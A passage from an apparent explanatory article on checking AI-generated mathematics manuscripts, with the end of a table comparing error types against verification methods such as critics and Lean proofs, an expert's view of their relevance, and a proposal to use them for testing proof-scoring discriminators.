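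| Wrong sign in an argument | Unlikely to detect it | If the critic finds it | If someone checks every step | Yes, once translated |
| Written proof differs from Lean proof | No | If the critic reads both | If a criterion asks | No |
| Correct result of little interest | At best indirectly | Can argue the point | If an expert applies it | No |

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his area, number theory, and told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him. Only one had been formally verified.

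The manuscripts could also provide an unusually good test of discriminators, because researchers could score the unverified ones before anyone knows which proofs are right. As OpenAI adds more Lean proofs, which it plans to do over time, researchers could compare the scores of the manuscripts that pass with those that fail. They would have to allow for the likelihood that the easiest results get translated into Lean first, and there may be too few failures for a clear answer.
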